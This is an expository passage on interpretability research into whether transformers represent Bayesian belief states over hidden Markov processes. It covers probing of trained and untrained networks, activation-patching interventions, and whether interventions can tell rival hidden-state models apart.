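In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and found that the belief states could be recovered almost as well from untrained transformers. When the letters gave strong evidence about the state, the average error was 0.042 bits for trained networks and 0.046 for untrained ones (converted from nats). Using a list of the last four letters gave a slightly lower error than either. Riechers and colleagues found a large gap between trained and untrained networks, so the result of this comparison seems to depend on the process and the method.

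X's interventions give some evidence that the network uses the information about the state in its activations. Each intervention replaced an activation with one from another sequence. When the letters gave strong evidence about the state, the replacement changed the output by an average of 0.34 bits if the two activations belonged to different inferred states, and by 0.013 bits if they belonged to the same one. When the letters gave weak evidence, the average changes were 0.004 and 0.001 bits, respectively.

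Comparing rival algorithms is a stricter test than checking for only one. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares several prediction methods, from counting pairs of letters to spectral methods, in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each method, it measures how well a probe decodes the method's internal variables from the model's activations. It then patches the same subspace from one sequence into another and checks whether the output agrees with that method's prediction.

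*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's calculation. A transformer's attention processes all positions in parallel, so it can't easily update a belief state one letter at a time. The paper reports that attention heads instead carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating, and that a modified form of the exact equations predicts the attention patterns and the geometry of the activations. This evidence is closer to what the implementation reading of "approximates a Bayesian model" requires.

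### Can an intervention choose the hypotheses?

Even a successful intervention may not favour one decomposition. In the repeating process, the probability that the next outcome is a 1 is always between 1/3 and 2/3. Swapping activations between real histories moves the prediction within this range, and both models can explain that. We could push the activations further, until the network predicts a 1 with near certainty, as the next-outcome model does when its hidden state is 1. But no history produces those activations, so the result would show how the network's output extrapolates without identifying the hypotheses it uses.

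Internal structure that the predictions don't require is more informative. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict the behaviour of two interacting agents. It reports that the beliefs about each agent occupy separate subspaces and can be replaced one at a time. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions, although not every process behaved the same way. A network that represented only the joint probabilities of both agents' states could predict equally well, so this separation is evidence about the mechanism that the joint law can't provide. It favours a model with two hidden variables over one with a single combined variable, but doesn't settle which points in each subspace count as hidden states.
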